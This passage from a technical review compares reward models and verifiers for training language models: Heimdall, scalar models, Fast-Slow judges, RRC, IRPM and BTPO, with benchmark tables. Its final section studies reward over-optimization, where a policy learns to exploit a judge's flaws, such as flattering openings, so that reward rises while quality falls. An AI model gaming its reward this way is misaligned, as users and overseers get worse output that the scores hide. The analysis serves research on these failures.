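| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 2.5% for 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% for 16× |

The verifier eventually overtakes majority voting because voting stops improving. In the main test, voting levelled off at about 128 solutions, since more samples don't help when the most common answer is wrong. A verifier can still pick out a correct answer that appears only once or twice, so the gain was largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH.

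Most of the other gains are small in absolute terms. The 3.8% gain on MATH is at most five of the 128 problems, and the 2.5% gain on GPQA is at most two of the 64 questions.

Better rationales reduce the compute needed for verification. The fine-tuned Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt. Singhi and colleagues found that most verifiers needed at least 32 rationales per solution, the number GenRM uses, to perform well. They suggest that more reliable rationales would reduce that number.

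They also worked out the best way to divide a compute budget $C$ between solutions and rationales. For the 8B Llama model, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of rationales per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split should thus have 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each. The number of solutions also grew faster than the number of rationales per solution for the other two models they tested.

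### Heimdall

Those verifiers learned by imitation or had no training in verification. Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a stronger one, Heimdall. This 32B model writes a long chain of thought about a solution and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Its reward is +1 when this verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong.

Shi and Jin removed every training problem for which all the sampled solutions were right or all were wrong. A verifier trained on such problems can earn rewards by judging how hard the problem looks, without finding any error in the solution. Accuracy was clearly lower when they left these problems in.

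Training raised Heimdall's accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%, and voting over repeated rationales raised it to 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used the AIME 2024 problems to choose the best version of the model. On AIME 2025, which they kept for testing, accuracy with voting was about 96%.

To choose an answer, they group the solutions by final answer and apply a rule called pessimistic verification, which lowers the score of answers with little support:

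$$\text{score}(a) = \bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{n_a M + 1}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average verdict on solutions with answer $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those solutions, $N$ is the total number of solutions, $M$ is the number of times the verifier checks each one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a verifier scores eight solutions once each and $\alpha$ is 0.5:

| Answer | Solutions | Score of each | Penalty | Final score |
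|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Majority voting would choose 12 and Best-of-N would choose 20. Pessimistic verification chooses 15, which has both a high score and some support.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which wrote the solutions, solved 54.2% of the AIME 2025 problems with one attempt. Majority voting levelled off at 70%, or 21 of the 30 problems. Pessimistic verification reached 83.3%, or 25 problems, with 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution. Four of the problems had only one correct solution among the 256. Heimdall found it for one of them, which majority voting could not have done. But this configuration requires 256 × 65 = 16,640 long texts per problem, counting each solution and its 64 checks.

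### A scalar model with the same budget

Montgomery and colleagues tested whether a small scalar model could outperform Heimdall at budgets people are likely to use. Writing $N$ solutions and checking each one $M$ times with a generative verifier requires generating $N(1+M)$ long texts. With a scalar model, scoring each solution takes a single quick pass, so nearly the whole budget can go towards generating solutions.

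The scalar model was a 1.5B reasoning model whose output layer was replaced with a scalar head. For each training problem, ten language models wrote one solution each, and the scalar model was trained with a Bradley-Terry loss to score every correct solution above every incorrect one. At test time, it saw only the final write-up of each solution, because including the solver's chain of thought made it less accurate.

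These are the percentages of problems solved when the same 32B solver that Shi and Jin used wrote 32 solutions:

| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest scalar score (Best-of-32) | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by scalar score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
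| Pessimistic verification with scalar scores | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the scalar model did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests. The more solutions it scores, the more likely a wrong one is to get the highest score. Combining its scores with the vote worked better than either method alone on all four tests, but it improved on majority voting by only 0.5 to 2.5 points, and 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem.

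Writing 32 solutions took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs per problem, and scoring them with the scalar model added 2%. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, nearly 76 times as much as the scalar model. The scalar model scored the 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to check each one twice.

The equal-budget comparison used AIME 2025, with pessimistic verification on Heimdall's side as well. Checking each solution twice was the best setting for Heimdall:

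| Budget per problem | Better method |
|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs | Scalar model with voting, by 6.1 points |
| $1 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs | Scalar model with voting, by 2.5 points |
| Above $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs | Heimdall |
| 13.8 minutes | Scalar model with voting, by 15.3 points |
| 15.7 minutes | Scalar model with voting, by 2.8 points |
| Above 22.5 minutes | Heimdall |

When Heimdall checked each solution only once, the scalar model with voting was better at every number of solutions tested, up to 128.

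A budget of $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs is enough for about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or about 9 solutions that Heimdall checks twice. With a smaller budget, there is often no correct solution among those Heimdall checks. With a larger one, additional solutions help little, and more accurate checking becomes worth the extra compute.

The 15.3-point lead that Montgomery and colleagues highlight in their summary was measured at a budget unusually unfavourable to Heimdall. According to their timings, 13.8 minutes is enough to write and check only one or two solutions with Heimdall, while the scalar model can choose among about 16. With two more minutes, Heimdall can check four solutions, and the lead falls to 2.8 points.

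Model size also explains much of the difference in compute. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the scalar model, so writing accounts for a factor of only about 4 in FLOPs. A 32B scalar model would therefore save much less compute, though it would still avoid the delay of writing token by token. Montgomery and colleagues did not test a 1.5B judge that writes critiques.

Heimdall has a substantial advantage at large budgets. The scalar model improved on majority voting by at most 5.1 points on AIME 2025, whereas Shi and Jin's largest Heimdall configuration scored 13 points above the level where majority voting stopped improving.

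All of these methods depend on final answers that a program can compare. Essays have no such answers, so there is no majority vote to combine with a scalar score. Developers therefore can't use these results to decide which kind of reward model is more accurate for the same compute in chat or creative writing.

### Writing only when the case is uncertain

The Fast-Slow Thinking judge saves computation by reasoning only when its immediate verdict is uncertain. It first computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its next token, which takes one pass, and then calculates two measures of confidence.

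One measure is the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B". If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.8. For the 8B model, a difference below 0.642 counts as low. The other measure is the average negative log probability of the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B". A low value means that some probability has gone to irrelevant tokens, which suggests low confidence. Wu and colleagues set each threshold at the measure's average over training examples that the model had judged correctly.

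If confidence in the first verdict is low, a program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a new verdict. The model can reuse its earlier processing of the input.

According to the paper, the model reasons only when both measures are low. That rule should trigger reasoning less often than using either measure alone, and so save more tokens. But combining the measures saved fewer tokens than using either one alone on all three benchmarks, so the model probably reasons when at least one measure is low.

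The table compares the 8B hybrid with the same model when it always reasons:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, hybrid | Tokens saved | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 21.2 → 11.9 |
| RM-Bench | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 25.1 → 16.3 |
| JudgeBench | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 32.1 → 29.0 |

The savings are smallest on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three. Across all the benchmarks, the hybrid gave an immediate verdict in 39% of cases. Of these 5,687 verdicts, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them.

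Reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, it corrected the immediate verdict in 25.7% of cases and made it wrong in 18.1%. A hybrid that always picked the better mode would score 90.3, so choosing better when to reason could improve accuracy far more than the current hybrid does.

A simpler switch that uses only the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B" may offer a better tradeoff between token use and accuracy. Across the three benchmarks, it used an average of 41% fewer tokens than constant reasoning, and its average accuracy was 0.1 points lower. Wu and colleagues prefer the combined rule because it stays closer to full reasoning on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

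*ThinkJev* (2026) found a similar limit on savings outside reward modelling. When a confidence threshold determined whether Qwen3.5-27B reasoned before deciding, the model got 81.6% of 8,359 test decisions right, compared with 82.7% when it always reasoned and 62.2% when it never did. But it still reasoned on 62.4% of the decisions and saved only 19% of the reasoning tokens.

Even with these savings, the Fast-Slow hybrid takes an average of 19 seconds per case, about 160 times as long as its own immediate verdict. That is a lot of time for a narrow lead over Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which writes no critique. The hybrid also judges responses in pairs, so ranking a group of 8 by comparing every pair once would require about 17 written rationales if it reasoned as often as it did on the benchmarks.

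## How fine and how well calibrated the scores are for reinforcement learning

A reward model can pick the better response in nearly every pair and still be a poor guide for training a policy. Static accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order, but GRPO turns scores into advantages, so the distances between them matter too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore require that a better response get a higher reward and that the difference between two rewards be proportional to the difference in quality.

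Suppose four responses have true qualities of 9, 8, 2 and 1. Rewards equal to these qualities would give advantages of 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. A reward model that scores the responses 3, 2, 1 and 0 ranks them correctly, but its advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then reinforces the second response only a third as strongly as the best one, even though it is almost as good.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response about 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model computes this probability from the difference between the two responses' scores. Its average loss is lowest when the probability equals the actual share of preferences for that response, so training encourages calibration, at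 least on data like the training data.

Calibration is usually measured with the Brier score, the mean squared error between the predicted probability and the outcome. If people prefer the first response in 70% of cases, always predicting 0.7 gives a score of 0.21, and always predicting 1 gives 0.30.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that score differences match differences in quality. Nearly everyone may prefer a response with one fewer typo, although it is only slightly better. A calibrated model would then predict a strong preference for a small improvement.

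### Ties and tiny differences

A judge that writes whole-number scores often gives several responses the same score. If it scores four responses 8, 8, 8 and 7, the mean is 7.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The GRPO advantages are then 0.58 for each of the 8s and −1.73 for the 7, so training strongly discourages the worst response and reinforces the other three equally. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 1 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. If the judge gives all four responses an 8, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal for that prompt.

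A scalar model almost never produces a tie. Scores of 2.31, 2.27, 2.19 and 1.42 give advantages of 0.72, 0.61, 0.39 and −1.72, which also separate the three good responses. But scores of 2.31, 2.30, 2.29 and 2.28 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so GRPO turns differences of 0.01 into full-sized updates. If those differences are noise, the policy still learns from them, and a tie would have been better.

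*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) helps answer whether small differences in score carry information. In the study, four off-the-shelf judges scored responses from 1 to 9. A judge assigns a probability to each of the nine numbers, but the score it writes shows only the most likely one. The alternative is to average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

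Suppose a judge gives response A a 10% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 30% of a 9, and gives response B 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but A has the higher mean, 8.2 compared with 7.8.

Across all settings, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the RewardBench results for two judges that scored each response separately and without reasoning first:

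| Judge | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, mean score | Pairs tied on most likely score | Mean's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 35% | 69% |

A tie counts as half right, so choosing correctly in 72% of GPT-4o's ties adds about 3.7 points, nearly the whole gain. The small differences were therefore informative, but they were still wrong in about three in ten cases. GRPO would amplify those errors as much as the correct differences.

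Asking for a finer scale didn't reliably reduce ties. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, slightly more than before. Its mean scores, rounded to whole numbers, tied in 3% of pairs, down from 16%.

Developers can also average several written scores, much as DeepSeek-GRM adds up its votes. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32B judge to write scores from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. With one score per response, the judge tied the two responses in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2 with one score to 81.4 with eight. Breaking ties would have added less than 4 points even if every broken tie had come out right, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong verdicts.

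### Why confidence disappears after a rationale

An answer-only judge can avoid ties because its reward is the probability of a verdict token, which can take any value between 0 and 1. This works less well when the judge writes a rationale first, because the rationale usually makes clear which response is better, so nearly all the probability goes to the matching token.

When a judge writes a rationale before its verdict, the uncertainty lies in which rationale it happens to write. Even if three in ten rationales would favour the other response, the judge assigns its verdict a probability near 1 after writing a single rationale.

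Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this collapse in a pointwise judge trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. After reasoning, 42.3% of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, with only 11.7% in between. Such a judge might give four decent responses scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.997, and GRPO would amplify these meaningless differences too.

Written scores also become more concentrated when the judge reasons first. Wang, Zhang and Choi rescaled the scores to a 0-to-1 scale and measured the average standard deviation of each judge's distribution on RewardBench. For GPT-4o, it was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after a brief explanation. When GPT-4o chose between two responses instead of scoring them, reasoning reduced it from 0.065 to 0.002.

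Reasoning also removed much of the benefit of using the mean. When the four judges scored responses separately on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for the most likely score. Nearly all of the mean's improvement came from the three small judges, as GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points. But the small judges did better with reasoning when choosing between two responses. Each judge wrote only one short explanation and had not been trained to judge with reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to judges such as RM-R1.

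Using the whole distribution also improved calibration. MT-Bench often has several human judgments for each pair of responses, so the target is the share of people who preferred each response. Without reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely score lowered GPT-4o's squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.142 to 0.104. When GPT-4o ranked pairs, its squared error was always lowest without reasoning.

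Neither study measures the calibration of a scalar model, so they don't show which kind of reward model is better calibrated. Extreme probabilities can be well calibrated, because a judge that gives a probability of 0.95 only needs to be right in 95% of those cases. But the HelpSteer3 judges that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained got at most 84.2% of RM-Bench pairs right with one vote. A judge with similar accuracy that is nearly certain in almost nine cases out of ten would be overconfident.

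### RRC: rewards from counted wins

To see how much an improvement in ranking helps in training, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar model and a critique-then-verdict judge from the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both learned from the preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference, but only the judge also learned from the annotators' written feedback.

The judge was clearly better than the scalar model at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each model to train an 8B Llama policy with GRPO, in groups of eight responses. They tested the policy on AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a language model prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4's across 805 user requests. The win rate was 27.4% before reinforcement learning, 30.5% after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training with the judge. The judge's lead of 0.9 points is about seven requests.

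The judge's reward in this test was the usual probability that a response beats a single reference response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the collapse of that probability after the judge reasons. They add that the probability reflects the judge's confidence, which may not match how strongly people prefer a response. Using a single reference may also be a problem, because two responses that both clearly beat it get similar rewards.

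Their alternative, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), uses only the judge's choices and counts wins. It has two versions.

**Self-competitive ranking** compares every pair of responses in the group and gives each response a reward of 0.1 per win. With voting, the judge decides each pair eight times and the majority wins. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. To resolve this cycle, the algorithm starts with the widest margin and ranks A above B, then B above C. That puts A above C, so it ignores the 5 to 3 verdict. A gets 0.2, B gets 0.1 and C gets nothing. On AlpacaEval2, resolving such cycles added 0.6 points with the 3B judge and 1.9 with an 8B judge.

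**Anchor-guided ranking** compares each response with eight anchor responses that a fixed reference policy wrote in advance. A response gets a reward of 0.1 for each anchor it beats. The reference policy has to be fixed because anchors written by the policy in training would improve along with it, and the same response would get a lower reward as training went on.

In self-competitive ranking, reward differences don't quite follow differences in quality, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues say they do in both versions. Once any cycles are removed, eight responses always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, however much or little they differ. Comparing responses with anchors comes closer, because two similar responses should beat about the same number of anchors. If all eight responses beat the same number, the group gives no signal.

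These are the AlpacaEval2 win rates of policies that reasoned before answering:

| Reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Judge: verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Judge: wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Judge: wins within the group, 8 votes | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Judge: wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Judge: wins against anchors, 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 |

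The paper highlights the improvement for the 8B judge, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Anchors account for 3.6 points and voting for the other 1.9. The pattern was similar with a Qwen policy, which reached 27.8% with the 3B scalar model, 30.9% with the judge's probabilities and 35.8% with anchors and voting.

Counting wins takes many more judgments than using verdict probabilities. For a group of eight, the verdict-probability method needs 8 judgments, self-competitive ranking 28, anchors 64, and anchors with eight votes 512. The paper presents anchors as needing less computation than self-competitive ranking, but for a group of eight they need fewer judgments only if there are three anchors or fewer. It reports that training took 10.5 hours with verdict probabilities and 11.8 hours with anchors and voting, a surprisingly small increase for 64 times as many judgments.

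The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the 3B verdict-probability method as many judgments as RRC, its win rate reached only 32.8% with majority voting. Averaging the probabilities from several rationales gave 30.1%, even though averaging should recover some of the lost uncertainty. But these tests appear to have repeated the comparison with a single reference response, so they don't show whether counting wins works better than averaging probabilities over the same eight anchors.

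The paper also didn't turn the scalar model's scores into ranks. If a scalar model improved as much from that change, the benefit would come from using ranks as rewards rather than from the judge's greater skill at ranking.

### IRPM: pointwise scores from pairwise data

Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), which Song and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trains a judge to write better scores using only preferences between responses. A pointwise judge avoids the computation needed to compare responses with one another, but training one usually requires human ratings of single responses, which cost more to collect than preferences.

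For each training pair, it works as follows:

1. The judge reads the chosen response alone and writes four critiques, each ending in a score. It does the same for the rejected response.
2. A program calculates the mean score of each response.
3. A critique of the chosen response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected response's mean, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the chosen response's mean, and −1 otherwise.
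4. GRPO calculates advantages separately for each response's four critiques and updates the judge.

Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 4 and 3. The means are 6.5 and 5. The critiques that scored the chosen response 8, 7 and 6 earn +1, and the one that scored it 5 earns −1. For the rejected response, the critique that scored it 7 earns −1 and the other three earn +1. In each set of four, three critiques have an advantage of 0.58 and one has −1.73, so the judge learns mainly to avoid the two critiques that put the pair in the wrong order.

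Song and colleagues trained on about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, leaving out those where annotators had only a slight preference or none. If annotators called a response "much better", a critique of it earned the reward only if it scored the response more than one point above the other response's mean score.

They also tried a softer reward that follows the Bradley-Terry formula more closely. For a critique that gives the chosen response a score of $s_i$, it is

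$$R_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \sigma(s_i - s_j')$$

where $s_j'$ are the $G$ scores of the rejected response. Training with this reward collapsed, and the scores ran to the extremes of the scale.

GRPO's normalisation helps to explain the collapse. Suppose two critiques each give the rejected response a 2, and two others give the chosen response a 9 and a 10. The critiques of the chosen response earn rewards of 0.9991 and 0.9997. Both scores put the pair in the right order, but GRPO turns the tiny difference in reward into advantages of −1 and 1, which pushes the judge towards 10. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the adjustment shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows. IRPM's standard reward avoids the problem because all four critiques earn the same +1 once their scores clearly put the pair in the right order.

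This table compares models trained from Qwen3-32B on the same filtered data:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM beats the scalar model by 5.5 points and nearly matches the pairwise judge. The critique accounts for only part of a lead like this. Training an 8B version to write only the score, without a critique, lowered its average from 74.0 to 71.6.

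Song and colleagues tested IRPM as a training signal by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the WebInstruct dataset. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one score per response and to 56.6% with four. With one score, IRPM beat the 32B Reward Reasoning Model and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model from 2024. With four, it also beat the 32B RM-R1. The scalar model had a different base and different training data, so comparing it with IRPM doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique.

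A separate comparison of running times did use the same base, data and hardware for all three methods:

| Method | Hours to train the reward model | Hours of reinforcement learning | Seconds of judging per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 | 108 | 560 |

Reinforcement learning is much faster with IRPM than with a pairwise judge. The scalar model is the fastest at every stage, and it takes less than half as long as IRPM overall, including the time to train the reward model. Song and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a policy trained with this scalar model.

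### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Bradley-Terry loss to a judge that reasons. Most judges trained with GRPO receive a reward for the right verdict. The paper's method, BTPO, instead trains the judge to maximize the probability it gives to the observed human preferences.

The difficulty is that the data record which response people preferred but not the reasoning that should lead there. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the rationale as a latent variable, an unobserved step to average over. The judge writes a rationale $o$ about a response $y$, and a program then asks whether the response is good and reads off the probability of "Yes". The strength of the response is the average of this probability over all the rationales the judge might write:

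$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\,p(\text{Yes} \mid y, o)\,\big]$$

The predicted probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$ is then $p(y_c)/(p(y_c) + p(y_r))$, and the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one.

The judge can't average over every possible rationale, so it samples four for each response. Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the rejected one. The averages are 0.5 and 0.25, and the predicted preference is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. Two weights then determine the update:

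- **The weight of the pair** is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong preference, here 0.33. A pair that the judge already gets right with 95% confidence would have a weight of only 0.05.
- **The weight of each rationale** is its share of the total for that response. For the chosen response, the shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

Training raises the probability of "Yes" for the chosen response and lowers it for the rejected one. It also makes rationales more likely if they led to a high probability of "Yes" for the chosen response, and less likely if they did so for the rejected one. With only four rationales, the gradient estimate is approximate, but it approaches the true value as the number of rationales grows.

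The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss weights each preference pair, and GRPO's normalisation removes that weight. Feng and colleagues tested how much the weight matters, using judges built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and three sets of preference pairs. "Fixed rationales" means that the untrained model wrote the rationales in advance, and a scalar model learned to score the responses with them.

| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
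|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar model with fixed rationales | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the weight of the pair | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

The weight determined whether the critique model beat the scalar model or lost to it. Fixed rationales added at most 0.9 points, so most of BTPO's gain came from learning to write better rationales. The gain was largest in mathematics, as expected from the argument for critiques.

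Judges trained with ordinary GRPO did much worse than the scalar model. With a 7B Qwen base, the pairwise GRPO judge scored 64.7, 52.2 and 53.7 on the three tests, compared with 70.4, 61.4 and 85.4 for BTPO. Feng and colleagues conclude that earlier methods fail because they ignore the structure of preferences. This seems too broad, since judges trained with GRPO do well on mathematics in many other studies. The GRPO judges in this study had no supervised training beforehand, and every judge used a single rationale. The published RM-R1 judge did have supervised training beforehand and still scored only 55.0 in mathematics, little better than guessing. This could be partly because its usual format doesn't match these tests.

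BTPO's averaged probabilities should suit GRPO because they can vary continuously and training ties them to the strength of preference. But Feng and colleagues measured only static accuracy, and didn't check whether the probabilities were calibrated or use them to train a policy.

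## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind of reward

Static accuracy measures a reward model only on a fixed set of responses, but during training the responses keep changing because the policy learns to write whatever scores well. This often leads to over-optimization, where the policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses, as measured by a separate reference, stops improving and then falls.

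Suppose a reward model overrates any response that opens with a compliment. If only one response in a hundred opens that way, the flaw barely affects accuracy on a benchmark. But training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy may soon open nearly every response with a compliment, and the reward model would then overrate nearly all of them.

In one run, Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy to write stories, using a 4B reasoning judge's verdicts as the reward and a larger model's ratings as a reference. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the 4B judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the larger model fell from 803 to 502.

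These are Elo ratings, which come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to many head-to-head comparisons. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

By this formula, the training judge would pick the later stories in 72% of comparisons, and the reference would pick the earlier ones in 85%. The two sets of ratings come from separate fits, so ratings can be compared only within each set.

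### Judges of stories, with and without reasoning

That run belongs to a larger experiment on whether answer-only or reasoning judges train better policies. It had four stages:

1. Fine-tune Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs to predict which story got more votes, without reasoning first. This model is the reference, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs.
2. Have the reference label about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories.
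3. Use these labels to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in an answer-only and a reasoning version.
4. Use the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, have the policy write stories for a fixed set of prompts, and have the reference compare them.

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, and most of that advantage came from reinforcement learning. Before training, the 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 60.0% of pairs. Training it to imitate rationales from Qwen3-32B raised agreement to 64.7%, while training it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) instead raised it to 83.2%.

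When the judges trained policies, the order usually reversed. The table shows how far the answer-only judge's policy was ahead at its peak, in Elo points from the reference:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
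| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained against the answer-only judge were better in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each policy's five best ratings gives the same seven wins and a lead of 107 points.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. With the 4B reasoning judge, larger policies declined sooner. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. A more capable policy may find a judge's flaws faster, although Raychev and colleagues caution that the ratings alone can't establish this.

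Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the 4B policy's peak from 1488 to 1719. The improvement was less steady with reasoning judges, where the policy peaked at 1507 with the 8B judge and 1451 with the 14B judge.

Training against the answer-only judge also showed no over-optimization when the policy had more freedom to change. In online DPO, the coefficient β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100. This test was shorter than the main runs, so over-optimization might have appeared later.

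Even among versions of one judge, the most accurate wasn't the best for training. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B reasoning judge at several points during its own training. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, although its static accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

The DPO loss suggests one reason. For a pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen reference model. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it doesn't. The gradients of these two losses differ by

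$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The effect of a wrong label thus depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions, and static accuracy counts all their errors equally. Training also discards the pairs on which a judge's two verdicts cancel, so each judge's policy learns from a different selection.

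Another possible reason is that GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges only for their verdicts. The judges may have learned to write rationales that lead to the right choice between human-written stories but become unreliable on the policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues suggested both explanations but tested neither.

The reasoning judges here were more accurate on the static test, so LitBench's finding that reasoning made judges of stories less accurate doesn't explain the reversal.

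### Doubts about the reversal

The reversal could come from the judges' training rather than their reasoning, because only the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO. An answer-only judge trained with GRPO would help separate the two explanations. *StepWiser* included such judges for mathematics, but this experiment didn't.

The choice of reference may also have favoured the answer-only judges. The reference is an answer-only Qwen3 model with supervised training, and the judges are smaller Qwen3 models trained in the same way on its labels, so they may share its mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of machine-written story, a policy can score higher with the reference without writing better. The reference learned only from human-written stories, so its 79% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it rates a policy's output late in training.

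Raychev and colleagues checked the result by having another, much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, compare the best answer-only policy with the best reasoning policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only policy won 17 comparisons in the setting with 4B judges and 25 in the setting with 14B judges, or 42 of 80 in total. The 95% interval for its win rate is 42% to 63%, so the check doesn't show which policy was better.

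The new judge's win counts suggest that the reference exaggerated the difference. Leads of 135 and 269 Elo points should produce about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, more than the new judge recorded. Noise in its verdicts could explain part of the shortfall, because noise would pull the counts towards 20. The new judge was another answer-only Qwen3 model, and no people rated the stories.

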